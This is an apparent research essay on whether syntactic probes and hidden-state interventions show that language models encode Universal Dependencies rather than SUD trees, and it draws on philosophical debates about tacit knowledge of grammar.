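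The treebank used for training appears to follow the rule. In a GitHub discussion of the English Web Treebank, *iobj/obj (with ccomp and xcomp) consistency in matrix verb annotations*, tzshi (2018) found 903 cases of a verb followed by an object and then a complement of this kind. Some of these have no second verb, such as *consider her honest*, so not all match the test questions. Another 20 cases have an indirect object instead. Later contributors debated whether the noun after *allow* should count as a direct or an indirect object, but this affects only the label on the link, because the noun depends on *allow* either way.

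The UD distances are therefore not constant.

| Distance in links | *see him eat* | *expect him to eat* | *think he ate* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject to verb, as Chen and Chin intended | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subject to verb, by the UD guidelines | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *What* to subject, as Chen and Chin intended | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *What* to subject, by the UD guidelines | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| *What* to verb, by the UD guidelines | 1 | 1 | 1 |

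A probe that had learned UD perfectly would put the embedded subject and verb closer together in the finite clause, because its training trees do. The central finding therefore follows from the training target and isn't evidence of structure beyond UD. Chen and Chin note that attaching the pronoun to the main verb would lengthen the distance, but argue that this doesn't matter as long as the distance is constant. It isn't constant, because *he* can't be the object of *think*.

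The automatic check could not reveal the problem because spaCy attaches the pronoun to the lower verb in all three questions. Chen and Chin had removed *convince* and *require* from their list of verbs because spaCy labeled the noun after them as an object. In UD, the noun after all of their bare and infinitival verbs is an object.

UD predicts a change of one link in finite clauses, but the observed changes are between 0.10 and 0.29. Probes tend to compress such differences. In Kennedy's study, the average probe distance was 1.50 for words one link apart, and 1.82 and 2.04 for words two links apart. So an imperfect probe for UD could produce a small shift.

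UD doesn't predict the increase seen in infinitival clauses, but these clauses have *to* between the subject and the verb, and Chen and Chin accept that word distance alone would predict an increase. Vigneaux and colleagues found that longer word distances make links harder for probes to recover, so an effect of this size is unsurprising. Perhaps UD explains the decrease and word distance explains the increase.

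The comparison with *expect* in both questions does not help, because the UD distance is still two links in *expect him to eat* and one in *expect he ate*. Kennedy's results are safer because the raising and control sentences have the same UD trees, and *what* is one link from the embedded verb in all three of the BERT study's questions.

### Changing the main verb inside the model

Chen and Chin's last experiment uses activation patching, which changes a model's hidden states while keeping the words fixed. They ran a model on *What did she expect him to eat?* but, in an early layer, replaced its hidden state for *expect* with its hidden state for *think* from the matching finite question. They then measured the probe distances in later layers. If the hidden state for *think* carries the information that a finite clause follows, the distance between *what* and the embedded subject should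 grow, and the distance between subject and verb should shrink. Swapping in the opposite direction should reverse both effects, which gives four predictions for each model.

All four shifts had the predicted sign in 8 of the 13 models. In 11 models, swapping in at least one direction moved both distances as predicted. The shifts were typically between 0.2 and 0.6. Exchanging two verbs of the same class, such as *think* and *say*, had smaller effects with no consistent sign. Random signs would rarely satisfy all four predictions in as many as 8 models. Even if the shifts from the two directions of swapping always mirrored each other, random signs would satisfy all four in only about three of the 13.

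The exceptions follow no obvious pattern. In Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the distance from *what* to the subject moved the wrong way in both directions. In Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, inserting a finite verb pushed the subject and verb apart instead of together. The reported shifts may also be somewhat inflated, since Chen and Chin looked at up to three neighbouring layers and reported the largest significant shift.

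The experiment rules out an explanation based on *to* or on the form of the pronoun, because neither changes. It also shows that the main verb's hidden state influences how the model represents the words after it. It doesn't show that phases are the reason, because *think* signals a clause with its own subject in UD just as it does in phase theory, and UD also predicts that the subject and verb will move closer together.

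The distance between *what* and the subject appears to be better evidence against a UD explanation. Under the UD guidelines, it should fall from three links to two in finite questions, but it rose in all 13 models. Patching in a finite verb also raised it in 11 of them.

UD could explain this too, because all 13 models are causal and can't use later words. *What* is the first word of every question, so its vector is the same in all 3,000 of them and doesn't change when the main verb is patched. Any change in the distance between *what* and the subject must therefore come from the subject's vector.

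A vector that is the same in every question can't encode which verb *what* belongs to. In *What did she see?*, UD makes *what* the object of *see*, one link away. In *What did she see him eat?*, *what* is two links from *see*. A causal model computes the same vectors for *what* and *see* in both questions, so the probe has to return the same distance. If the probe has learned from simpler questions to place *what* next to the main verb, the path to the embedded subject is two links in both the bare question (*what* – *see* – *him*) and the infinitival one (*what* – *expect* – *him*), but three in the finite question (*what* – *think* – *ate* – *he*). The distance should then increase clearly for finite clauses and change little for infinitival ones, much as Chen and Chin observed. Inserting *think* should also move the two distances in opposite directions.

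This explanation is a conjecture, and it does not extend to BERT, which can give *what* a different vector in each question. But it is easy to test, since training and evaluating the probes for all 13 models took Chen and Chin less than two hours on a single graphics processor. One could convert UD-EWT so that the noun after verbs like *expect* and *see* depends on the lower verb, then retrain the probes. The subject–verb distance would then be one link in all three questions. If the probe distance still shrank in finite clauses, Chen and Chin's conclusion would have the support it now lacks. If it no longer shrank, the original shrinkage came from the annotation.

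### Languages with a known grammar

Every test on English depends on someone's analysis of English. Researchers can avoid this by writing a grammar, generating text from it and training a language model on that text. They then know the tree used to generate each sentence.

Most such studies use context-free grammars, which consist of rules for expanding one symbol into others, such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase". If each rule has a probability, the grammar also determines how likely each sentence and each tree is. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) used a grammar of this kind, estimated from the Penn Treebank, in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*

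They first asked what an ideal model of such text would compute. A sentence can have several trees under one grammar, and the best prediction of a masked word takes all of them into account. The Inside–Outside algorithm, a standard method for these grammars, does this efficiently. For each stretch of words $i$ to $j$ and each phrase type $A$, it computes the probability that the words form a phrase of that type in the sentence $w$:

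$$P(A_{i,j}\mid w)=\frac{\text{inside}(A,i,j)\times\text{outside}(A,i,j)}{P(w)} .$$

The inside term is the probability that $A$ expands into those words. The outside term is the probability that the grammar generates the rest of the sentence with an $A$ in that position. In *chased the cat from the room*, for example, the grammar might give a probability of 0.7 to trees where *from the room* modifies the verb and 0.3 to trees where it modifies *the cat*. Then *the cat from the room* is a noun phrase with probability 0.3.

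Zhao and colleagues proved that the algorithm is optimal for predicting masked words in text from such a grammar. They also designed a transformer by hand, with 50 layers and 15 attention heads, that approximates the algorithm well enough to parse the Penn Treebank with an F1 above 70%. They then trained models on generated text and probed them, recovering approximate trees and the phrase probabilities that the algorithm computes. Representing several analyses of a sentence can therefore help a model predict words, but a probe trained on single gold trees tests for only one.

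Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented grammars with no connection to English. Their strings can be hundreds of symbols long, and short stretches are ambiguous, so a model can't parse them by looking only at neighbouring symbols. GPT-style models learned to generate valid strings. Probes on their hidden states recovered almost perfectly where phrases ended and which types of phrase each symbol belonged to. BERT-style models did worse on deeply nested structure.

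These studies show that transformers trained only on strings can come to encode the structure that produced them. But both trained their probes only on structure from the generating grammar, so they don't show whether a probe could decode a false analysis equally well. If the grammar groups three symbols as [[A B] C], one can easily construct a rival by regrouping them everywhere as [A [B C]], then train a second probe on the rival trees. These trees contain the same information as the originals, and a short program could convert them back.

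If the probe for the rival trees did as well as the probe for the true trees, high accuracy would not identify the right tree, even in a language that has one. If the probe for the true trees did clearly better, and the rival trees were no taller or harder to predict, there would be more reason to trust a similar difference in English.

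## Whether the decoded tree is the one the model uses

A probe that recovers exactly the right tree does not show that the model uses it. Researchers test this by comparing probe scores with the model's grammatical behaviour, or by editing the model's hidden states and observing whether its predictions change.

### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If models rely on the trees that probes recover, we might expect models with higher probe scores to make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, from families such as GPT-2, Llama, RoBERTa and T5. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a set of 67 English tests with 1,000 pairs of sentences each. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and a slightly different unacceptable one, as in *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina* and *The prints of every vase aggravates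 Nina*. A model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

They trained three syntactic probes on each model, all with UD trees. The first is the structural probe, the second replaces its matrix with a rotation and a rescaling of each dimension, and the third predicts each word's head directly. They also trained a control probe, because a model with generally better hidden states could do well on both the syntactic probes and BLiMP even if it made no use of trees. The control probe predicts how far apart two words of the same part of speech are in GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context.

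Each of the 32 data points pairs one model's probe score on BLiMP's acceptable sentences with that model's BLiMP accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a straight line to these points for each probe. The adjusted R² estimates how much of the variation in BLiMP accuracy the probe score accounts for.

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
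| Rotation and rescaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, on the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

The first slope means that a model whose UUAS is 10 points higher scores about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. None of the slopes is statistically significant, and the control probe predicts BLiMP accuracy about as well as the syntactic probes do.

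Only one of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, the agreement of words such as *herself* with the noun they refer to, was significantly related to a syntactic probe. But the control probe, which was trained on nothing syntactic, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms. Agarwal and colleagues therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from a single correlation of this kind.

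They also looked at individual links in four of the hardest tests. In the example above, the link between *prints* and *aggravate* should help a model choose the verb form. In three of the four tests, the probe's result on the link and the model's result on the pair agreed (both right or both wrong) only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. This low rate is hard to interpret by itself. If the structural probe finds the link in 95% of sentences and the model gets 50% of the pairs right, their results can agree in at most 55% of cases, however closely the two are related. It would be more informative to compare the model's accuracy when the probe finds the link with its accuracy when the probe misses it.

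Finally, Agarwal and colleagues asked whether UUAS was higher on the sentences that each model judged correctly. Only 8 of the 67 tests showed a significant difference for at least five models. In the other 59, the scores for correctly and incorrectly judged pairs largely overlapped for most models. But UUAS counts every link in the sentence, and a test may depend on only one.

The choice of UD also affected which sentences Agarwal and colleagues could use. In a sentence with *have alarmed*, *have* agrees with the subject, but UD attaches the subject to *alarmed*. They excluded pairs in which UD had no link between the subject and the agreeing verb, which left only 236 and 345 of the 1,000 pairs in the two agreement tests. SUD attaches the subject to the auxiliary, so it should provide a relevant link for many of the excluded pairs. Repeating the analysis with SUD probes would show whether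 that link predicts the model's choices better.

### What a weak correlation leaves open

Models may use their trees even if probe scores and BLiMP scores are only weakly correlated across models. Suppose every model encodes the link between subject and verb well enough, and uses it to choose the verb form. Their BLiMP scores would then differ for other reasons, such as knowledge of rare words. The correlation with probe scores could be zero even if removing the link would make every model fail.

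A sample of 32 models is also too small to rule out a moderate relationship. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the structural probe's slope of roughly −0.04 to 0.30. Comparing sentences within one model is a more direct test of whether the model uses the tree, but the result is still a correlation. The results show that one can't predict a model's grammatical accuracy from its probe score, which is the conclusion Agarwal and colleagues emphasise.

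Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, looked for the same kind of gap with a smaller and more specific test. In *John told Mary to leave*, Mary is the one who should leave. In *John promised Mary to leave*, it is John. They wrote 48 sentences of these two types in English, Chinese and German and measured three things:

- **Behaviour:** whether the model gives the right name a higher probability than the other when asked who leaves, averaged over two ways of asking.
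- **Output readout:** whether the right name scores higher when they apply the model's own output layer, which turns hidden states into word scores, to the hidden states of an earlier layer.
- **Probe:** whether a linear probe can identify the right name from the hidden states.

| Model | Behaviour | Best output readout | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 59.4% | 70.8% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 51.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
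| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 79.2% | 79.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 57.3% | 68.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 51.0% | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.2% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 46.9% | 58.3% | 66.7% |

The probe did at least as well as the output readout in every model, and the readout did at least as well as the behaviour. The largest gap was in Qwen3-0.6B Instruct on *promised* sentences, where the probe reached 90% accuracy and the model answered 25% of direct questions correctly. An accuracy that far below 50% suggests the model tends to pick the nearer name.

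This order is partly a result of the method. The behaviour column is an average, while the other two columns report the best result from many layers, and the probe score is also the best across several combinations of words. A classifier that guesses on 48 items has a standard error of 7 points, so the best of several dozen would often exceed 60%. Picking the best result could explain the Gemma probe scores, but not scores above 90%.

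A probe could also solve the task by learning which verbs behave like *promise*. To check, Lu and colleagues tested probes on verbs missing from their training data. For the *promised* type, only Qwen3-14B's probe remained accurate, at 94%, down from 96%. In the other six models, the probe depended heavily on which verb was used, so its accuracy isn't good evidence that those models encode who leaves.

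Lu and colleagues then pushed the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B Instruct along the direction that the probe had learned. None of the answers they targeted changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Replacing hidden states with those from another sentence did change answers, but it worked best at layer 26, ten layers after the probe's best layer. In two models without instruction tuning, it worked best within about two layers of the probe's best layer. A highly accurate probe can therefore find a direction that has no effect on the model's answers.

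These results concern who leaves, not the trees themselves. The *told* and *promised* sentences have the same basic UD links, so the probe had to recover information that those links do not contain.

### Editing hidden states towards another reading

Ambiguous sentences allow a more direct test of whether models use trees. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) gave BERT sentences such as *The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling*. The missing word should be *was* if *the dog* starts a new clause, and *were* if *the boy and the dog* are falling together.

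They trained a probe on one layer of BERT and then changed that layer's hidden states in small steps until the probe returned a tree close to the one for the reading they wanted. Write $h'$ for the edited hidden states, $p$ for the probe, $t'$ for the target tree and $L$ for the probe's error. Each step has the form

$$h' \leftarrow h'-\eta\,\nabla_{h'}L\big(p(h'),t'\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. BERT and the probe stay fixed. BERT's remaining layers then process the edited hidden states and predict the missing word. If BERT uses the structure that the probe reads, an edit towards the plural reading should make *were* more likely.

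Edits with distance probes had this effect, and nonlinear distance probes worked better than linear ones. With the largest probe, editing towards the plural reading significantly increased the probability of plural verbs in layers 6 to 14, among others. In layers 4 to 21, it increased that probability significantly more than editing towards the singular reading did. The edits also worked on sentences such as *When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran*, where an adverb such as *immediately* fits one reading and a noun or pronoun such as *she* fits the other. Edits with depth probes had no consistent effect on either set of sentences. No probe had a consistent effect on a version of BERT trained to answer questions.

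In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), Tucker, Eisape and colleagues suspected that some of these results were false negatives. If the hidden state contains the same information twice, the probe may read one copy while BERT's later layers use the other. Editing the probe's copy would then leave the prediction unchanged.

They found evidence of such duplication by estimating how much information BERT's vectors contain about a word's depth in the tree. The first half of the vector contained 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the second half 2.6, and the whole vector only 2.7. If the two halves contained separate information, the total would be nearer 4.8.

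They therefore set random parts of the hidden state to zero while training the probe, so that it had to learn to use every copy. Edits made with depth probes trained this way changed the predictions of BERT and, this time, of the question-answering model. One of the question-answering model's test items was *The happy stranger saw the angry men and the angry women were tall. Who was tall?* Edits to layer 2 shifted its predictions by at most 2% with standard probes, but by roughly 20% with a probe trained with half its input set to zero. Edits could also improve the model's answers to harder questions, such as what was green in *The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green*.

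The new probes were less accurate than standard ones on the treebank, even though edits made with them had larger effects. So the more accurate probe doesn't necessarily decode the information the model uses.

The method found no effect in two versions of BERT trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Their predictions never shifted by more than 1%. But both models predicted that the second sentence followed for every test item, so their bias toward that answer may have been too strong for any edit to change it.

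### Editing an unfinished parse

*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to GPT-2, which predicts the next word before the sentence is complete. Its probes predict the steps of a parser that builds a tree from left to right. For *the dog slept*, the parser reads *the* and *dog* and attaches *the* to *dog*. It then reads *slept* and attaches *dog* to *slept*. At any point, the parser holds a stack of partial trees that it has not yet connected.

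In *Even though the band left the party*, *the party* can be the object of *left*, as in *... left the party, we stayed*, or the subject of a new clause, as in *... left the party went on*. Eisape and colleagues edited GPT-2's hidden states so that the probe favoured one of these analyses, then measured the probability GPT-2 assigned to each continuation.

Eisape and colleagues compared three probes. The first used the structural probe's distances and depths to choose the next step. The second gave the vectors of the top two words on the stack to a small nonlinear network, and the third used all the previous words and no explicit stack. Only edits with the nonlinear network changed GPT-2's predictions as expected. The effect was largest at layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, where the edits made continuations such as *went on* about eight times as likely on average. (The paper also gives the increase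 as 3 nats, but that would be a factor of 20, while an eightfold increase is 3 bits.) They describe the effects as small in absolute terms.

The edits affected more than the choice between the two readings. GPT-2's predictions for continuations compatible with both readings or with neither did not change in the expected way. Of the three probes, the one without a stack predicted the parser's steps best, but again the most accurate probe was not the one whose edits worked.

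### Why these edits cannot choose between UD and SUD

Unlike Chen and Chin's patching, these three studies tested whether their edits changed the models' predictions, so they provide some evidence that BERT and GPT-2 use structure that tree-trained probes can decode. All three trained their probes on dependency trees from the Penn Treebank. None names the formalism, but they build on Hewitt and Manning's code, so it was probably Stanford Dependencies rather than UD. None repeated the edits with a different formalism.

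Even a successful edit with a UD probe would not be evidence against SUD, because a change in a sentence's reading usually changes both its UD tree and its SUD tree. In *The girl saw the boy with the telescope*, either the girl uses the telescope or the boy has it. UD attaches *telescope* to *saw* or *boy*, and SUD attaches *with* to one of the same two words. The table shows how some of the tree distances differ between the two readings.

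| Pair of words | UD, girl uses it | UD, boy has it | SUD, girl uses it | SUD, boy has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *saw* – *telescope* | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| *boy* – *telescope* | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| *saw* – *with* | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| *boy* – *with* | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In both formalisms, the distance from *saw* to each word of *with the telescope* is one link longer in the second reading than in the first, and the distance from *boy* to each of those words is one link shorter. Of the 28 distances between words in the sentence, the same 15 change by the same amounts in UD and SUD. An edit that makes the model switch readings therefore supports both formalisms equally.

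The match is less exact in sentences with auxiliaries, but the problem remains. In *The woman saw the boy and the dog was falling*, UD attaches *dog* to *falling* and SUD attaches it to *was*. In the plural reading, both schemes attach *dog* to *boy*.

### A proposed edit with different predictions

An intervention can distinguish UD from SUD only if it changes a link in one formalism's tree and leaves the other's unchanged. The following proposed design has not been tried.

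A model such as BERT can be given *The dogs near the cat ___ chased the fox* and made to choose between *have* and *has*. In SUD, *dogs* depends directly on the missing auxiliary. In UD, *dogs* and the auxiliary both depend on *chased*. A model that chose the auxiliary by following SUD links would go straight from the gap to *dogs*. One that followed UD links would go from the gap to *chased*, and then to its subject, *dogs*.

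We would train one linear probe on UD and another on SUD, then edit the hidden states in two ways. The first edit would make the SUD probe attach *cat* instead of *dogs* to the gap, while penalizing any change in the UD probe's distances. The second would make the UD probe attach *cat* to *chased*, while penalizing any change in the SUD probe's distances.

| Edit | Prediction if the model follows SUD links | Prediction if the model follows UD links |
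|---|---|---|
| None | *have* | *have* |
| Only the SUD subject changes to *cat* | *has* | *have* |
| Only the UD subject changes to *cat* | *have* | *has* |

Random edits of the same size would show how much any disturbance changes the model's choice. Setting parts of each probe's input to zero during its training, as in the 2022 study, would reduce the risk that the probe misses the copy of the tree the model uses. The experiment may be impossible. If both probes use the same directions in the hidden states, no edit could change one tree without changing the other, and the result would favour neither formalism.

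### When almost any algorithm fits

The proposal uses linear probes because an intervention proves little if the mapping between the network and the grammar can be arbitrarily complex. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves a strong version of this for causal abstraction, a method for showing that a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers look for a map between the network's hidden states and the algorithm's intermediate variables, then change a variable's value through the map and check whether the network's output changes as it would in the algorithm.

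For verb agreement, one algorithm might store the noun attached to the auxiliary, as in SUD, and another the noun attached to the main verb, as in UD. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different hidden states.
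- Some hidden state in every layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, both agreement algorithms would match the same network, and so would many that no linguist would propose.

They also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. Pythia models had to complete texts such as *Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to*, where the answer is *Juana*. The algorithm's single intermediate variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. With a nonlinear map, interventions on Pythia models with random weights produced the algorithm's predicted output 100% of the time, even though these models can't do the task. With a linear map, the match was nearly perfect only after the model had been trained.

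Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for linear maps, but say they can't justify the preference formally. They compare the problem to the older debate about how complex a probe should be, which they think remedies such as selectivity haven't resolved.

The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their learned maps on names absent from training, the match was poor. The proposed experiment should therefore also use nouns and verbs the probes have not seen.

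The edits to BERT and GPT-2 are less vulnerable to this objection than causal abstraction, where the map is trained to produce the output that the algorithm predicts. Tucker, Eisape and their colleagues trained their probes only on trees, so their edits could easily have failed to change the model's predictions, and several did. But their clearest results came from nonlinear probes. If such a probe can convert between UD and SUD, successful edits with it are weak evidence of which one the model uses.

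### Trees as an additional input

Another way to compare formalisms is to give their trees to a language model and see which ones improve its predictions. *Linguistic Frameworks Go Toe-to-Toe at Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling* (Prange, Schneider and Kong, 2022) combines a pretrained transformer with correct graphs from seven formalisms, some syntactic and some semantic. Semantic graphs that group words into larger units helped most, ahead of phrase structure trees, syntactic dependencies and semantic dependencies. The benefit varied greatly between parts of speech.

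A formalism's usefulness as an input is different from its presence in the model, and can even point the other way. If a model already encoded a tree perfectly and used everything in it that helps prediction, adding the tree would bring no improvement. A large improvement suggests that the graph supplies something the model lacks or can't use well. In terms of information, the most that a graph $G$ can add to the prediction of the next word $W$ from the preceding context $C$ is

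$$I(W;G\mid C)=H(W\mid C)-H(W\mid C,G).$$

This quantity depends on what the graph reveals beyond the context. Annotators draw a correct graph after reading the whole sentence, so even the part that covers the first few words can reveal how the sentence continues. In *Even though the band left the party*, a graph that doesn't attach *party* to *left* suggests that another verb is coming. GPT-2 doesn't have that information when it predicts the next word. If UD trees improved its predictions more than SUD trees did, the difference could come from what the annotation reveals about later words, and would not show that GPT-2 encodes or uses either kind of tree.

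## What it would mean to know one grammar rather than an equivalent one

An experiment can show that a model uses SUD rather than UD only if we know what it means for a model to have one grammar and not the other. Philosophers have debated the same question about people since 1970, asking what could make it true that a speaker knows one grammar rather than another that generates exactly the same sentences.

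### Rules that fit and rules that guide

The philosopher Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammar books. Both grammars generate the same infinite set of sentences, and the boys end up speaking alike. Each grammar fits all the boys, meaning that it correctly describes their speech, but it guides only the boys who learned it, since guiding is a matter of cause and effect. On Quine's strict definition, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it, so neither grammar guides native speakers of English, though both fit them.

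Quine objected to Noam Chomsky's view that speakers have unconscious rules, so that one of two grammars that produce the same sentences can be right and the other wrong. Quine agreed that speakers must build sentences in some treelike way, because they can produce sentences they have never learned. But he saw no clear sense in which they unconsciously prefer one system of rules to another that produces the same sentences. Trees may help linguists state rules simply, and Quine thought this was a strong argument for using them, but the argument holds whether or not speakers have the trees in their heads.

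One grammar might divide *look at it* into *look at* and *it*, and another into *look* and *at it*. Asking speakers which division is real doesn't help, because we don't yet know what would make a division real. Quine thought the evidence would have to go beyond which sentences speakers accept. It might include which transformations or inferences they are disposed to make. Speakers who turn *They looked at it* into *It was looked at* might seem to treat *look at* as a unit, but a grammar with the other division could add a rule that gives the same result.

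Asking a chatbot to parse a sentence has the same problem. If it can recite both the UD and SUD guidelines, its ability to state a rule doesn't show which rules, if any, guide its predictions.

Probing provides evidence that Quine did not consider, because hidden states are not behaviour. But a match between hidden states and UD trees still shows only that the trees fit the states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a bicyclist rounding a corner. Equations from physics correctly describe the bicyclist's movements, but the bicyclist doesn't need to know them. Similarly, UD and SUD trees can both fit a model's hidden states well without either guiding the model.

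### Chomsky's reply

Chomsky replied in later books that Quine had described the ordinary situation of every science. More than one theory always fits the evidence, yet physicists do not conclude that there is no fact about which theory is true. Linguists can also use evidence of any kind, including how children learn and how other languages work. Facts about Japanese could help linguists choose between two grammars of English if only one of them fits a general account of the languages children can learn.

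Martin and Smith (1974) point out that Quine extended this kind of indeterminacy to all theories that go beyond observation. Quine also allowed that further inquiry might convince him that speakers have an unconscious grammar, but he first wanted a criterion, meaning an account of what the evidence would be evidence for.

The need for a criterion is more obvious with language models, because researchers who have a model's weights can compute and change every hidden state. If they did so and still couldn't choose between UD and SUD, more measurements might not help. The problem is worse without limits on the map between network and algorithm, because Sutter and colleagues prove that almost any algorithm then matches the network. Someone who agrees with Chomsky could answer that a complete set of measurements still needs a theory to explain it, and that the best theory may need one kind of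 tree.

Quine's problem differs from the one that children face. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the argument that the sentences a child hears are compatible with many grammars. Many of those grammars differ in which other sentences they allow, so linguists can test them. For example, after *The keys to the cabinet*, a rule that makes the verb agree with its subject gives *are*, while a rule that makes it agree with the nearest noun gives *is*. Quine's two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so no test of this kind can separate them. Good results on agreement tests are therefore evidence that a model uses hierarchical rules rather than linear ones, but not that it uses UD rather than SUD.

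### One state behind many sentences

Gareth Evans proposed a criterion in 1981, and Martin Davies developed it in 1987. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains it with Evans's example of a tiny language that has ten names, ten predicates and therefore a hundred sentences, one of which means "John is bald".

One theory of this language lists what each of the hundred sentences means. Another has 21 axioms, of which ten give the meanings of the names, ten give the meanings of the predicates, and one gives the rule for combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning. According to Evans, speakers tacitly know the second theory if they have a separate internal state for each word, and that state helps to cause their understanding of all ten sentences that contain the word. Tacitly knowing the list would require a hundred separate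 states, one for each sentence.

Evidence about which grammar speakers know can come from how they learn and lose sentences. If they have one state per word, they should understand a new sentence once they have met both its words in other sentences. If illness or injury destroys their understanding of one sentence, they should tend to lose others that contain the same words. Davies added evidence from revision, which can show whether speakers have one general rule for combining names with predicates or a separate rule for each predicate. A change to the general rule would affect all the sentences, while a change to one predicate's rule would affect only the ten sentences with that predicate.

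Tacit knowledge in this sense is much more limited than belief. Evans compared a person who believes that a substance is poisonous with a rat that has learned to avoid it. The person can use the belief in countless ways, such as keeping the substance away from children or giving it to an enemy, while the rat only avoids the substance. A speaker's tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule is more like the rat's, because the speaker uses it only in dealing with sentences. Saying that a model tacitly knows SUD would therefore not mean that it has beliefs about grammar.

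### Applying the criterion to auxiliaries

UD and SUD trees do not by themselves predict which of a model's abilities should fail together. For that we need rules that refer to the trees. Here are simple rules for *the dog sleeps* and *the dog has slept*. (A finite word is a verb or auxiliary that shows tense, such as *sleeps* or *has*.)

| Ability | Rules using SUD links | Rules using UD links |
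|---|---|---|
| Choosing *sleeps* or *sleep*, and *has* or *have* | One rule: a finite word agrees with its own subject. | Two rules: a finite main verb agrees with its own subject, and an auxiliary agrees with the subject of the verb it depends on. |
| Working out who sleeps | Two rules: it is the main verb's own subject or, if an auxiliary governs the verb, the auxiliary's subject. | One rule: it is the main verb's own subject. |

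By Evans and Davies's criterion, a model tacitly knows the SUD rule for agreement only if one internal state helps to produce the right form in both sentences. Damaging that state should cause errors with both *sleeps* and *has*. If the model has the two UD rules instead, it should be possible to damage one ability without damaging the other. For working out who sleeps, the predictions are reversed. A model could have one shared state for agreement and another for working out who sleeps, and so follow SUD for the first and UD for the second.

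Some work on language models resembles Evans's evidence from loss. Millière and Buckner cite Lasri and colleagues (2022), who erased information about number (singular or plural) from a model's hidden states and found that this impaired agreement. That experiment can't distinguish between the two sets of rules, because both depend on whether *dog* is singular. To distinguish between them, an experiment would have to damage the step that carries the number from the subject to the finite word.

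Training experiments could also provide evidence. One could train a model on text in which other nouns separate subjects from main verbs but never from auxiliaries, then test it on *The dogs near the cat have slept*. A model might get this right even without having seen any separated subjects. Millière and Buckner report a 2025 study by Ahuja and colleagues in which models trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb still chose the right form when other words came between them. The evidence for a shared rule would therefore be how much better the first model did than one whose training text had no separated subjects.

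A structural probe does not provide this kind of evidence. It uses one matrix $B$ for every sentence, but that matrix is part of the probe. The probe's success shows that the hidden states of many sentences share a pattern, but it does not show whether a single state inside the model produces its behaviour in all of them.

UD can also make the same prediction as SUD if its rules are written differently. A linguist who uses UD could define a clause's finite word as the auxiliary if there is one and the main verb otherwise, then write a single agreement rule for both sentences. So the experiment can support one set of rules over another, but it supports one kind of tree over another only if we also restrict how rules may refer to trees, for example by preferring rules that follow as few links as possible.

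### Does a common cause require a grammar?

Wright accepts that evidence from learning and loss is important, but asks why it should favour a theory with an axiom for each word. We could keep the list of a hundred meanings and add that, for each word, a single state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains it. Similarly, researchers could describe the experimental result completely by reporting that one part of a model handles agreement for both main verbs and auxiliaries, without mentioning SUD.

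Wright also noticed that the second theory has 21 axioms but Evans counts only 20 states. A state for a name already disposes the speaker to combine that name correctly with any predicate, so the combining axiom seems to add nothing. Yet without that axiom, the theory doesn't give the meaning of any sentence. Wright concludes that Evans hasn't properly explained what the axioms describe.

Wright's own proposal begins with how we might explain homing pigeons' navigation, by designing a program that takes what a pigeon can sense as input and computes which way to fly. We would then look for evidence that pigeons embody the program, without expecting each instruction to match a separate brain state. On this approach, a language model might embody SUD even if no single state corresponds to the rule about auxiliaries. But Wright admits that we urgently need an account of what it is to embody information.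 Until we have one, the same model might equally well embody UD.

*Tacit Knowledge* (1997) defends Evans and Davies's account and argues that Wright's proposal relies on it rather than replacing it. The paper also supports Davies's mirror constraint, which requires the structure of a theory to match the causal structure of the speaker's ability.

### Can a language model have tacit knowledge?

In 1990, Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge in neural networks:

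- The network's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- When inputs and outputs share a pattern, a common cause inside the network handles them all.
- Those inputs share some physical property that brings the common cause into play.

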